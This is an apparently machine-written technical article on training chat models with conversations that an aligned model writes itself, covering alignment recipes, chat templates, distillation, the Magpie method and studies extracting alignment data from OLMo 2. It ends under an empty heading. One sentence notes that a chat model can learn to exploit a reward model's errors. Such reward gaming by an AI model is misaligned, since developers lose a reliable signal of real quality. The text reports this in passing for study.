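# Training language models on conversations an aligned model writes by itself, and what the data pass on

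## Aligned models, chat templates and training on another model's output

Language models now write a good part of the text used to turn a raw model into a chat assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, judges that model-written answers have largely displaced human ones as examples for a chat model to imitate, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. A developer can also have the teacher write the questions, so that one model produces the whole conversation between a user and an assistant. Such data cost little, but they can pass the teacher's habits directly to the student, including habits the developer never looked for.

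### From base model to aligned model

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as if the first question were part of a list. Lambert gave a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the Llama 3.1 family, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

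An aligned model has had further training so that it follows instructions and behaves as its developer intends. The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The data covered about 13,000 prompts, the texts the model has to respond to.

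For the second step the contractors ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single score, *r(x, y)*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

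Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. In the third step, the chat model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made answers with high scores more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this step, because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement and a chat model can learn to exploit its errors.

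The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, adjusted in training) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate these preferences with human values in general. Toxic output fell, but scores on two tests of social bias did not improve significantly. An aligned model that later serves as a teacher brings with it the group's preferences, the lower toxicity and the remaining social bias.

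*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen (*y*c) and one rejected (*y*r), and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

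where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before the training, and β sets how closely the two should stay together. The quantity *g(y)* measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. This is a statement about the gap alone, and Lambert points out that in practice both answers often become less likely, the rejected one by more.

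Training recipes have since grown larger. Tülu 3, whose developers published the whole procedure, was trained on about a million SFT examples, most of them written by models, and about a million preference pairs. It then went through a short round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check.

### The chat template

A base model processes text as a single sequence, so the developer must mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The chat template does this with special tokens, which are reserved entries in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies them as structural delimiters with no linguistic content.

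In the Llama 3 format, which *DUET* (2026) reproduces in full, the sequence opens with a marker for the beginning of the text. The word "user" follows between two header markers, then the user's question, for example "What is the capital of France?", and a marker that ends the turn. The software then adds the word "assistant" between the same two header markers. The model generates "The capital of France is Paris." and another end-of-turn marker, which stops generation. If the user asks something else, the software appends a new user header and the new question to the sequence. Many templates also allow a system message at the beginning, in which the developer can set a tone or supply the date.

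Every model family has its own markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five chat models, and warns that the wrong role tokens can corrupt a model's output. The templates range from special tokens much like Llama's to the plain words "User" and "Assistant" followed by a colon.

The model processes the whole conversation as a single sequence, in which only the markers distinguish one speaker from the other. The mechanism doesn't restrict the model to writing the assistant's turns. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an aligned model only the part of the template that comes just before the user's words, which it calls the pre-query template, so that the model writes the query too.

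### Learning from a teacher's text

Sequence distillation means training a student on text that a teacher has generated. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the objective as follows, for a dataset *D* of prompts *x* and teacher's answers *y*:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

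Training changes the student's weights θ to raise the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The second formula (the standard expansion) splits this into one prediction per token, each made from the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. This is ordinary SFT with a model in place of the human writer. The objective does not distinguish between the features of an answer that the developer wants and those that are incidental. The student learns to predict the tokens of a correct fact, a bullet point and a needless apology in the same way.

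Logit distillation uses more of the teacher. At every position a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and here the student has to match the whole set. With *q* for the teacher's probabilities and *V* for the vocabulary, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after the words "The meeting was" a teacher model gives 60% probability to "long", 30% to "tedious" and the rest to other words. Logit distillation trains the student on all these probabilities. In sequence distillation the student is trained on one sampled word, perhaps "tedious", and would need many samples after the same opening words to recover the proportions. With unlimited samples it could do so, because the average loss is lowest when the student's distribution over answers equals the teacher's. Sampled text is therefore a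 noisy record of the teacher's probabilities, which matters for subliminal learning, the finding that a trait can pass through data with no visible connection to it.

Logit distillation needs access to the teacher's probabilities and often requires both models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Training on conversations that a teacher has written in advance is sequence distillation, which needs only the text. The teacher can therefore be a commercial model behind a paid interface, and the student can come from another model family. People can also read and filter the text before using it. Many developers have lately taken up a third method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token. Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with such newer forms of distillation.

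### How developers came to use model-written instructions

Human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, and people asked to invent tasks tend to think of the same ones. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) therefore started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written and used GPT-3 to generate more. At each step, they prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated by the model, and it produced new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its wording did not overlap too much with any instruction already there. GPT-3 then generated inputs and answers.

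The process yielded 52,445 instructions. When one of the authors checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Yet training GPT-3 on the data raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. The generator was a base model, so it had no alignment to pass on. The data seem to have mostly taught GPT-3 the form of answering an instruction.

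In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seeds but used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, as the generator. Taori and colleagues obtained 52,000 examples for less than $500 and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. This is a thin evaluation, since all five judges came from the project itself. A more telling sign of inheritance is that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. They limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models.

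Alpaca's examples were single exchanges. In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write both sides of entire dialogues, each starting from a question on Quora or Stack Overflow. The 111,500 dialogues cost about $100. ChatGPT's answers in them were shorter than those it gives when asked one turn at a time, so for a later version the team had it generate the assistant's turns again, one by one.

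Baize was also one of the early models trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that uses few computing resources and recurs throughout the experiments on inherited traits. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights, the matrix *W*₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower matrices, *B* and *A*. The layer then computes *h = W*₀*x + BAx*, and training changes only *A* and *B*. For the 7-billion-parameter Baize model, this meant training 17.9 million parameters, about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

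Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) released UltraChat a month after Baize. The dataset, described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, contains 1.5 million dialogues between two separate instances of ChatGPT, one of which played the user. When that instance saw only the conversation so far, it tended to slip into the role of the assistant, so the team added prompts that gave it a user's personality. They also removed excessive thanks and politeness to make the user's side more realistic. UltraChat contains no queries from real users, but people designed the scheme of topics, text types and source documents that ChatGPT used to write the opening lines.

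Meanwhile, companies had begun to publish the weights of strong aligned models. Anyone could download and run Llama-3-Instruct, but Meta kept the model's alignment data private. Xu and colleagues gave this as their motive for Magpie. They wanted to see whether the model could be made to generate similar data without seeds or instructions.

### Two routes from teacher to student

A teacher model that writes whole conversations can shape a student through both its questions and its replies. The questions it chooses determine the topics, languages and difficulty of the training data. The student can also pick up the facts, errors, length, tone and refusals in the teacher's replies.

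Most experiments on inheritance isolate what a teacher passes on through its answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues, who use the term passive inheritance for unintended changes that a teacher's data cause in a student, had each teacher answer the same 52,000 Alpaca prompts. Because the prompts were identical, any difference between copies of one student trained on different teachers' answers must come from those answers. This design cannot detect anything a teacher passes on through its choice of questions.

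The two routes also work differently in most SFT, because the developer computes the loss only on the answers. The student still receives the query as context, but the loss excludes the query's tokens, a practice known as prompt masking. Wang and colleagues set the weight of the prompt to zero, Ding and colleagues counted only the model's responses, and Baize did the same from version 1.5. Lambert describes masking as the normal setting for instruction tuning and other post-training methods.

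With masking, the student is not directly trained to write queries like its teacher's, so the queries mainly affect what the student practises. If a teacher writes 10,000 questions about programming and three about grief, the student sees 10,000 examples of how the teacher talks about code and only three of how it consoles people, however well the teacher does so. Without the mask, the student would also learn to reproduce the questions, and so to imitate the teacher's choice of topics.

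## How a model is prompted to write both the user's query and the answer

In Magpie, Xu and colleagues generate a conversation by calling the same aligned model twice, cutting off the input at a different point each time.

### The two calls

Chat software joins three pieces of text into the input for a model:

$$x = T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}}$$

Here *q* is the user's query, which a person normally types. The symbol ⊕ means that one piece follows another, and *T*pre and *T*post are the pre-query and post-query templates. For Llama-3-Instruct, *T*pre is the user header, and *T*post is the end-of-turn marker followed by the assistant header.

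In the first call, the software sends the pre-query template and nothing else. The model generates one token after another until it produces the token that ends a turn. The example Xu and colleagues give is "What materials should I use to build a nest?" In the second call, the software places this query between the two templates, as if a user had typed it, and the model replies in the usual way (here with enthusiasm for the nest). The query and the reply together make one training example. In symbols, with *p*_θ for the model's distribution over continuations:

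$$q \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T_{\text{pre}}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}})$$

The first call works because the model predicts the next token at every position in its input, including inside a user's question. The software ignores those predictions when the user has already supplied the words, but Magpie samples from them. According to the documentation of Argilla's *MagpieGenerator*, which implements the method, chat training trains a model to predict an instruction after the pre-query tokens, so the model writes one as if it were the user.

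This method requires control over the raw token sequence. A commercial chat interface usually adds the template itself and requires a message to put inside it, so Xu and colleagues work with open-weight models.

Argilla's explanation is incomplete, because with prompt masking no training step directly rewards the model for predicting a sensible question after the user header. Xu and colleagues note that the method still produces good queries. They suggest that models keep "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions" and leave the question to future research. Part of the reason may be that the network uses the same weights at every position, so a training step that improves the answers also changes the predictions for the user's words. That alone would not explain why the changed predictions produce realistic questions.

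### Decoding settings and cost

Every first call starts from the same few tokens. If the software always took the most probable next token, the model would write the same query three million times, so all the variety has to come from random sampling. Xu and colleagues control it mainly through the temperature *T*, which rescales the model's raw score *z* for each token before the software draws one:

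$$p_T(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 75% and 25% at temperature 1.25. The second setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Xu and colleagues generated the dataset Magpie-Air with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They produced 300,000 conversations with each of the nine combinations of temperature (1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) and top-p (1, 0.995 and 0.99), and another 300,000 at temperature 1.25, for a total of 3 million. For Magpie-Pro, they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to produce 1 million conversations with four combinations in the same range.

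Higher temperatures increased variety but somewhat lowered quality. With top-p at 1, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the average distance between a query and its nearest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.50, measured on numerical representations of their meaning. The average quality rating fell from 3.19 to 2.88 out of 5, while difficulty hardly changed (2.21 to 2.30).

For the answers, they switched to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Their intuition, which they didn't test, was that this token is more likely to come from the model's training data. Greedy decoding also affects what a student can inherit. Suppose a teacher asked for a holiday destination gives 60% probability to Italy and 40% to Greece. Its greedy answer to that query always names Italy, so a mild preference becomes a fixed one in the training data.

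Both models ran on a server with four A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The 8B model took 1.55 hours to write 3 million queries and 50 hours to answer them, or 206 GPU hours. The 70B model took 3.5 hours to write 1 million queries and 150 hours to answer them, or 614 GPU hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that, at cloud prices, Magpie-Air cost $0.12 per thousand conversations and Magpie-Pro cost $1.10, which comes to roughly $360 and $1,100 for the full datasets.

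Magpie isn't much cheaper per conversation than earlier methods. Baize's dialogues from ChatGPT cost about $0.90 per thousand. Alpaca's examples cost up to $9.60 per thousand and were far shorter, averaging 67 tokens against 478 in Magpie-Pro. Magpie's practical advantage is that it needs neither seed questions nor a commercial model. The script for the 8B model runs on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, according to the project's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

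The trick works better on some models than others. According to the same instructions, it gives good results with Llama 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Phi 3. For Llama 3.1, the software must suppress markdown, the symbols that mark headings and bold text, while the model writes. Gemma-2 needs a filter that removes bad queries before the model answers them. Older families such as Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral produce "something interesting" but may need further corrections of this kind.

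### Longer conversations, chosen topics and preference pairs

To extend a conversation, the software appends another pre-query template after the first answer, and the model writes a follow-up question. Xu and colleagues observed that the model, especially the 8B version, sometimes stopped writing as the user in these later turns. To counter this, they added a system message describing a multi-round conversation in which the user asks initial questions and related follow-ups.

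The message does not fully solve the problem. In a sample from Argilla's documentation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writing as a small-business owner, asks what a social media campaign will cost. Still in the user's turn, it offers to outline the main expenses and begins a numbered list with "Time". The assistant's turn continues the list from number two. Each turn in the sample is limited to 64 tokens, so this may happen less often than the sample suggests, but UltraChat's simulated user also tended to slip into the assistant's role. A student model trained on such a conversation would be learning from an example in which the assistant completes the user's list instead of answering a question.

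A system message can also steer the topic. The software places it before the pre-query template, and the model continues with a query that fits the message. The mathematics message describes an assistant that gives step-by-step guidance and a user who will ask "a wide range of complex mathematical questions", but it doesn't request a question. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a system message in Chinese about answering questions in Chinese led to a Chinese query about the basic concepts and history of AI.

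Argilla's tool can pick among several system messages at random, for instance one about mathematics 80% of the time and one about writing 20%. Steering therefore gives the developer some of the control over subject matter that the basic method leaves to the model, and makes the developer partly responsible for what the data omit. The developer can also choose a subject by using a specialised teacher. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model for mathematics, wrote a problem about scaling a rectangle although the prompt named no topic.

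Plain Magpie data seem to need such additions. Xu and colleagues found that their first datasets contained few reasoning tasks, so they made a supplement of 150,000 queries on mathematics, code and reasoning.

The third variant produces data for DPO. Xu and colleagues first selected good queries from a range of task categories. For each query *x*, they sampled five answers from the teacher at temperature 0.8 and had a reward model, ArmoRM, score them. The best and the worst answer became the pair:

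$$y_c = \arg\max_{i \le 5} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{i \le 5} r(x, y_i)$$

They made 100,000 such conversations with each of the two Llama models. The teacher supplies the five answers, and the reward model determines which of the teacher's habits the student should strengthen and which it should avoid. If all five answers share a habit, both answers in the pair have it, so the pair can't train the student to avoid it.

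Because the two calls are separate, one model can write the queries and another the answers. Xu and colleagues did this for their MagpieLM models, selecting 550,000 queries for SFT and 200,000 for DPO from their datasets and generating the responses with Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The training settings in the model's public description, Magpie-Align's *MagpieLM-8B-Chat-v0.1*, mask the queries, so the student learned to imitate only Gemma's answers during SFT.

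### The eight filter metrics

Raw Magpie data contain duplicates, vague questions and poor answers. Xu and colleagues label every conversation with eight metrics and let the developer choose which metrics to filter on.

| Metric | How it works | What a filter on it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Number of characters in the query | Short or long queries |
| Output length | Number of characters in the answer | In most of the ready-made filters, the longest answers |
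| Task category | Llama-3-8B-Instruct picks one of 12 labels, such as "Math" or "Advice seeking" | A chosen mix of tasks |
| Input quality | The same model rates the query from "very poor" to "excellent" | Clear, specific and coherent queries |
| Input difficulty | The same model rates the query from "very easy" to "very hard" | Queries that demand more knowledge |
| Minimum neighbour distance | Distance in meaning to the most similar other query | Queries that do not repeat others |
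| Reward | A reward model, FsfairX, scores the answer | Answers the reward model favours |
| Reward difference | The answer's score minus the score of the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same query | Answers that improve on what the base model can already do |

The standard filter for Magpie-Pro keeps queries of at least average quality, removes repeats and drops answers with a reward of −12 or less. It then keeps the 300,000 conversations with the longest answers. The Magpie-Air filter is stricter, requiring queries to be at least "good" and of at least medium difficulty, and answers to score higher than the base model's. It also keeps the 300,000 conversations with the longest answers. Six of the seven ready-made filters select for length as their last step, so a student trained on the filtered data gets a far higher share of long answers than the teacher's unfiltered output contains.

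Xu and colleagues write that the reward threshold can remove low-quality responses, such as repetitions and refusals. A refusal is a poor answer to a harmless question, but the developer may want one after a dangerous question. The threshold can separate these cases only if the reward model scores them differently, so a developer who wants to pass on the teacher's refusals would have to check what the threshold removes.

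Llama-3-8B-Instruct both wrote the queries in Magpie-Air and rated their quality and difficulty, so it may have favoured its own work. Xu and colleagues had Qwen-2-7B-Instruct repeat the rating, and it gave the dataset even higher marks for both. This is evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't show that either model's ratings are accurate.

Later ratings suggest that difficulty labels are less reliable than quality labels. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a competing dataset of expert-level prompts, reports ratings of Magpie-Pro by three newer models. Their average quality scores were close, between 9.01 and 9.37, but for difficulty GPT-4o gave an average of 2.65 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 4.51. All three rated Magpie-Pro as easier than the new dataset. Models may therefore agree on which of two datasets is harder, but the effect of a fixed cut-off such as "medium" depends heavily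 on which model does the rating.

### Training sets that use the method

Xu and colleagues have released about 13.4 million conversations. The teacher models range from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and include models from the Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. A further set of 250,000 reasoning examples, from January 2025, draws on Llama, Skywork-o1 and QwQ. The last two are trained to reason at length before they answer.

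The most prominent later dataset built with this method is MagPie-Ultra, which *SmolLM2* (2025) describes as part of the training data for a family of small open models from Hugging Face. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model than Xu and colleagues had used, wrote a million three-turn conversations, with system messages steering it towards a balanced mix of tasks. Two smaller Llama models then checked the queries for quality and safety, ArmoRM scored the conversations, and another model found near-duplicates. The 431,000 conversations left after filtering make up the largest part of SmolTalk, a public dataset of 1.1 million examples.

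Hugging Face used system messages, although Xu and colleagues had recommended leaving them out by default. Xu and colleagues had tested a general-purpose message, about a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, and found that it made the queries easier and mostly worse. That test did not cover messages written for a specific kind of task, like the ones Hugging Face used.

SmolTalk also includes Smol-Constraint, a set of queries with detailed conditions on the answer, such as a required format. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote 550,000 of these using the Magpie method. Filtering removed about 90% because the conditions contradicted each other or the answer failed to meet them, and removing queries that overlapped with a public test left 36,000. A teacher can evidently write instructions that it cannot carry out, and the general filters might not catch this.

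Once such a dataset is public, its text can enter later models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (July 2025) introduced a fully open model with 3 billion parameters. The model's fine-tuning data, SmolTalk2, contain a subset labeled "smol-magpie-ultra". If that subset still contains the original answers, which Llama 3.1 405B wrote, SmolLM3 has learned from that model. Hugging Face also names Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B as generators of additional data in its summary of SmolLM3's training data for the European Union. Finding all the models that a model has learned from therefore requires tracing each dataset back to the model that wrote it.

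Other teams have taken the method beyond English. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) builds on MagPie-Ultra to make a Chinese counterpart of SmolTalk, with DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as teachers. It adds seven kinds of task, including translation and everyday talk, and keeps about 70,000 conversations after removing near-duplicates. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a different approach for Basque, in which the team generated English instructions from five prompts at ten temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2, then had a model translate them. They discarded queries that ended in a colon, because the text that should have followed was missing. They generated the English data twice, once with an 8B model and once with a 70B model, and trained each student only on data from the teacher of its own size, to avoid outside influence.

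The largest application is in pretraining. In *Every Sample Matters* (2025), Ant Group's CodeFuse and Ling teams report training their model Ling-Coder-Lite on about 150 million question-and-answer pairs on programming, or 163 billion tokens. They describe the teachers only as leading open-source models, and have published part of the data. Like Xu and colleagues, they advise a high temperature for the questions and a low one, or greedy decoding, for the answers. They used the pairs in the last phase of pretraining, which normally involves no prompt masking.

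The same method works when the model receives other material along with the template. *LongMagpie* (2025) supplies long documents, and the model writes questions about them. *Oasis* (2025) supplies images instead, so the choice of images controls the subject of the queries. In October 2026, *Instruction Mining From Images* extended this to several images at once. In all three, the queries depend on the developer's choice of material as well as on the teacher.

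Some researchers use Magpie to make one model imitate another so that text generation is faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger target model checks them, which saves time if the two mostly agree. *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding* (2025) has the target model write training conversations for its draft model. The paper lists eliminating dataset selection bias as an advantage, though the target model's own tendencies replace the developer's selection. This is useful for a draft model that should copy its target, but less useful for a student that is meant to become a balanced assistant. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to predict several tokens at once, uses a Llama 3.1 8B model already fine-tuned on Magpie data as one of its starting points.

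A dataset can have Magpie labels without containing any Magpie conversations. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applies the task categories to the Tülu 3 training mix and SmolTalk to compare them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses only the labelling part of the method to examine preference datasets, and replaces the original 8B judge with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because it is more reliable on quality and difficulty.

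## Where the self-written queries come from

A Magpie query may be new, or the model may have recalled it from its training data. Xu and colleagues suspected some form of memorisation but left the question open, and nobody outside Meta could settle it for Llama-3-Instruct because its alignment data are private. If the queries are largely recalled, a student trained on a Magpie dataset is learning from a partial copy of the teacher's training data.

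### A test on OLMo 2

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested the idea on OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is all public. The SFT set contains 939,344 pairs of questions and answers. The special tokens of the chat template first appear in post-training, the stages after pretraining, so Barbero and colleagues expected a prompt made of these tokens to make the model output post-training data.

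They sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter model at temperature 1. Each text started from an end-of-text marker, a user marker and a line break. An embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, then converted every generated text and every SFT example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The score of a generated text *g* is its similarity to the nearest example in the SFT set *D*:

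$$s(g) = \max_{d \in D} \; e(g) \cdot e(d)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of a text without its special tokens. A text that scores 0.95 or more counts as memorised. Barbero and colleagues call this approximate semantic memorisation, because the model may reproduce the content and structure of an example without its exact wording.

An arithmetic example shows why comparing characters alone can miss a close match. OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for *y* in (12)^3 × 6^4 ÷ 432 = *y*. The SFT set contains the same equation and the same correct answer, option E (5184), but the wrong options and some of the words around the solution differ. Normalised Levenshtein similarity, a standard string measure, divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1. Here it is 0.699, well below the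 usual cut-off of 0.9, so the text would not count as memorised, even though the embedding score is 0.986.

The generated solution is further evidence of recall because it has the same formatting errors as the training example. In both, the exponents appear as ordinary digits, and the denominators of two fractions are on a separate line. A model that solved the problem afresh would be unlikely to make the same errors.

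String matching found almost no memorisation in a sample of 100,000 texts. Embedding scores revealed much more, and Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts it by a factor of ten. They show the scores as histograms and give no overall percentage, so the share of recalled texts remains unclear. They also looked for the generated text closest to each SFT example. Some examples, especially those with many variants in the SFT set or similar texts in the earlier training data, were reproduced far more faithfully than others.

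The template affected the score. Across 1,000 texts per prompt, the average was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with the end-of-text marker alone. High scores on this scale should be read with caution, since even text generated without the user marker scores high on average.

### Recall or resemblance

Barbero and colleagues set the 0.95 threshold by hand after reading examples at different levels. Their published pairs show that the change from level to level is gradual.

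| Score | Generated text | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of saris listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with other wrong options |
| 0.97 | Round four integers to the nearest power of 2 | Nearly the same instructions with nine other integers |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
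| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza with 16 slices | How many friends shared a pizza with 24 slices |
| 0.90 | The cost of a rental car for a week, with a charge per mile | The cost of a rental car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
| 0.75 | The musical for which Kurt Weill wrote "September Song" | The composer of "Send In the Clowns" |

The question about Emily's height counts as memorised and the one about the pizza does not, although both are familiar exercises with new details. Lowering the threshold would greatly increase the memorisation rate, and raising it would exclude cases that most readers would accept as memorised.

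A bigger problem is that a query can score high whether the model recalled an item or sampled from the same distribution. The SFT set contains many exercises that differ only in their numbers, so a model that had learned the pattern without memorizing any single exercise could write a new one that closely resembles an old one. The rounding task in the table looks like such a case.

To separate the two explanations, experimenters could hold back some SFT examples before training and measure how close these come to their nearest neighbours in the rest of the set. If the held-back examples scored 0.95 as often as the generated texts, the scores would show only that the model had learned the distribution. Barbero and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their best evidence for recall is the individual cases, such as the garbled fractions, rather than the histograms. These cases establish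 that OLMo 2 recalls some of its training examples, but not how many of its queries are recalled and how many are new exercises built on a familiar pattern.

### How a model can recall questions it was not trained to write

Prompt masking, which removes the question from the loss, should make recall harder. Barbero and colleagues nevertheless report verbatim copies of masked questions and offer a tentative explanation. Suppose a training step with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ′ in order to make answer *A* more likely after question *Q*. To a first approximation, the probability of the question changes as follows:

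$$\log P(Q;\theta') \approx \log P(Q;\theta) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q;\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log P(Q;\theta)$$

If the last term is positive, the weight changes that make the answer more likely also tend to make the question more likely, even though the loss never rewarded the model for writing it. This would make the earlier point about shared weights precise, but nobody has measured whether the term is usually positive. Some of the copies may simply come from earlier training, since pretraining normally involves no masking and the examples that OLMo 2 reproduced best tended to closely resemble earlier training data.

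Models can also reproduce data used in reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by rewarding correct answers. Some samples began with a word-for-word copy of a training question, such as one on dividing two polynomials, followed by a chain of reasoning and the correct answer. The prompt contained more than a few markers. It described a conversation in which a user asks a question, and it ended with "This is the problem:". Almost any model would continue with a problem after that, so only the exact copies are surprising.

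After reinforcement learning, the model gave many training questions a higher probability than the base model did, in some cases 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻¹¹. The reward depends on the answer and does not directly train the model to write the question. Barbero and colleagues have no explanation for the increase.

### Training on the teacher's training data

If a teacher recalls its training examples, a student trained on its output learns indirectly from the teacher's original dataset. Barbero and colleagues tested how useful such a second-hand dataset is. They collected about 930,000 extracted examples, filtered and processed them with Gemini 2.5, and used them for SFT of OLMo 2 7B. For comparison, they repeated the SFT with the original data.

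The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.5% with the extracted data, 61.2% with the original). The model trained on the extracted data did better on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8% on GSM8K) and worse on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark (about 17% against 21%). The largest gap was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit (50.3% against 66.2%). Barbero and colleagues suspect that the extracted data contained too few examples of such instructions.

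They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. On four math tests, a Qwen2.5 7B base model trained on 57,000 extracted problems scored almost as well as one trained on the 57,000 originals. Gemini 2.5 cleaned the extracted data in both experiments and also removed incorrect math problems, so some of the data's quality may come from Gemini.

Without such cleaning, a student can learn errors that were not in the original. In the sari example, the original training example gives the correct price, 342 rupees. OLMo 2 recalled the question almost perfectly but chose the option 338, while its explanation gave 324. The embedding score of 0.98 is evidently a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Magpie generates its answer in a second call, which might correct an error like this one, but a badly recalled question would remain in the data.

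In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's training data a student memorises from text the teacher writes. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text, gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage, and let it write the rest. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the results. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The student had memorised 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained directly on the web text and 0.33% for the teacher. Most of the passages the student had memorised were easy ones that the directly trained model had also memorised. Only 50 were memorised by the student and the teacher but not by the directly trained model, compared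 with 18 under logit distillation.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found the reverse for translation models. Their student models never saw the original data, yet reproduced more of it than models of the same size trained on it directly. Exact matches were 3.4% more common, and a stricter kind of memorisation 57% more common. The students also hallucinated more, and the researchers warn that students inherit their teachers' faults along with their strengths.

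The task may partly explain the difference, because a source sentence restricts its translation far more than 50 tokens of web text restrict what follows. Neither experiment used Magpie data, where the teacher also writes the questions. Borkar and colleagues also counted only exact matches, a test that would miss most of the near-copies from OLMo 2. Their result is good evidence that a student need not store its teacher's training data word for word, but the student could still learn the same kinds of exercise, with the same omissions.

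### What the queries are about

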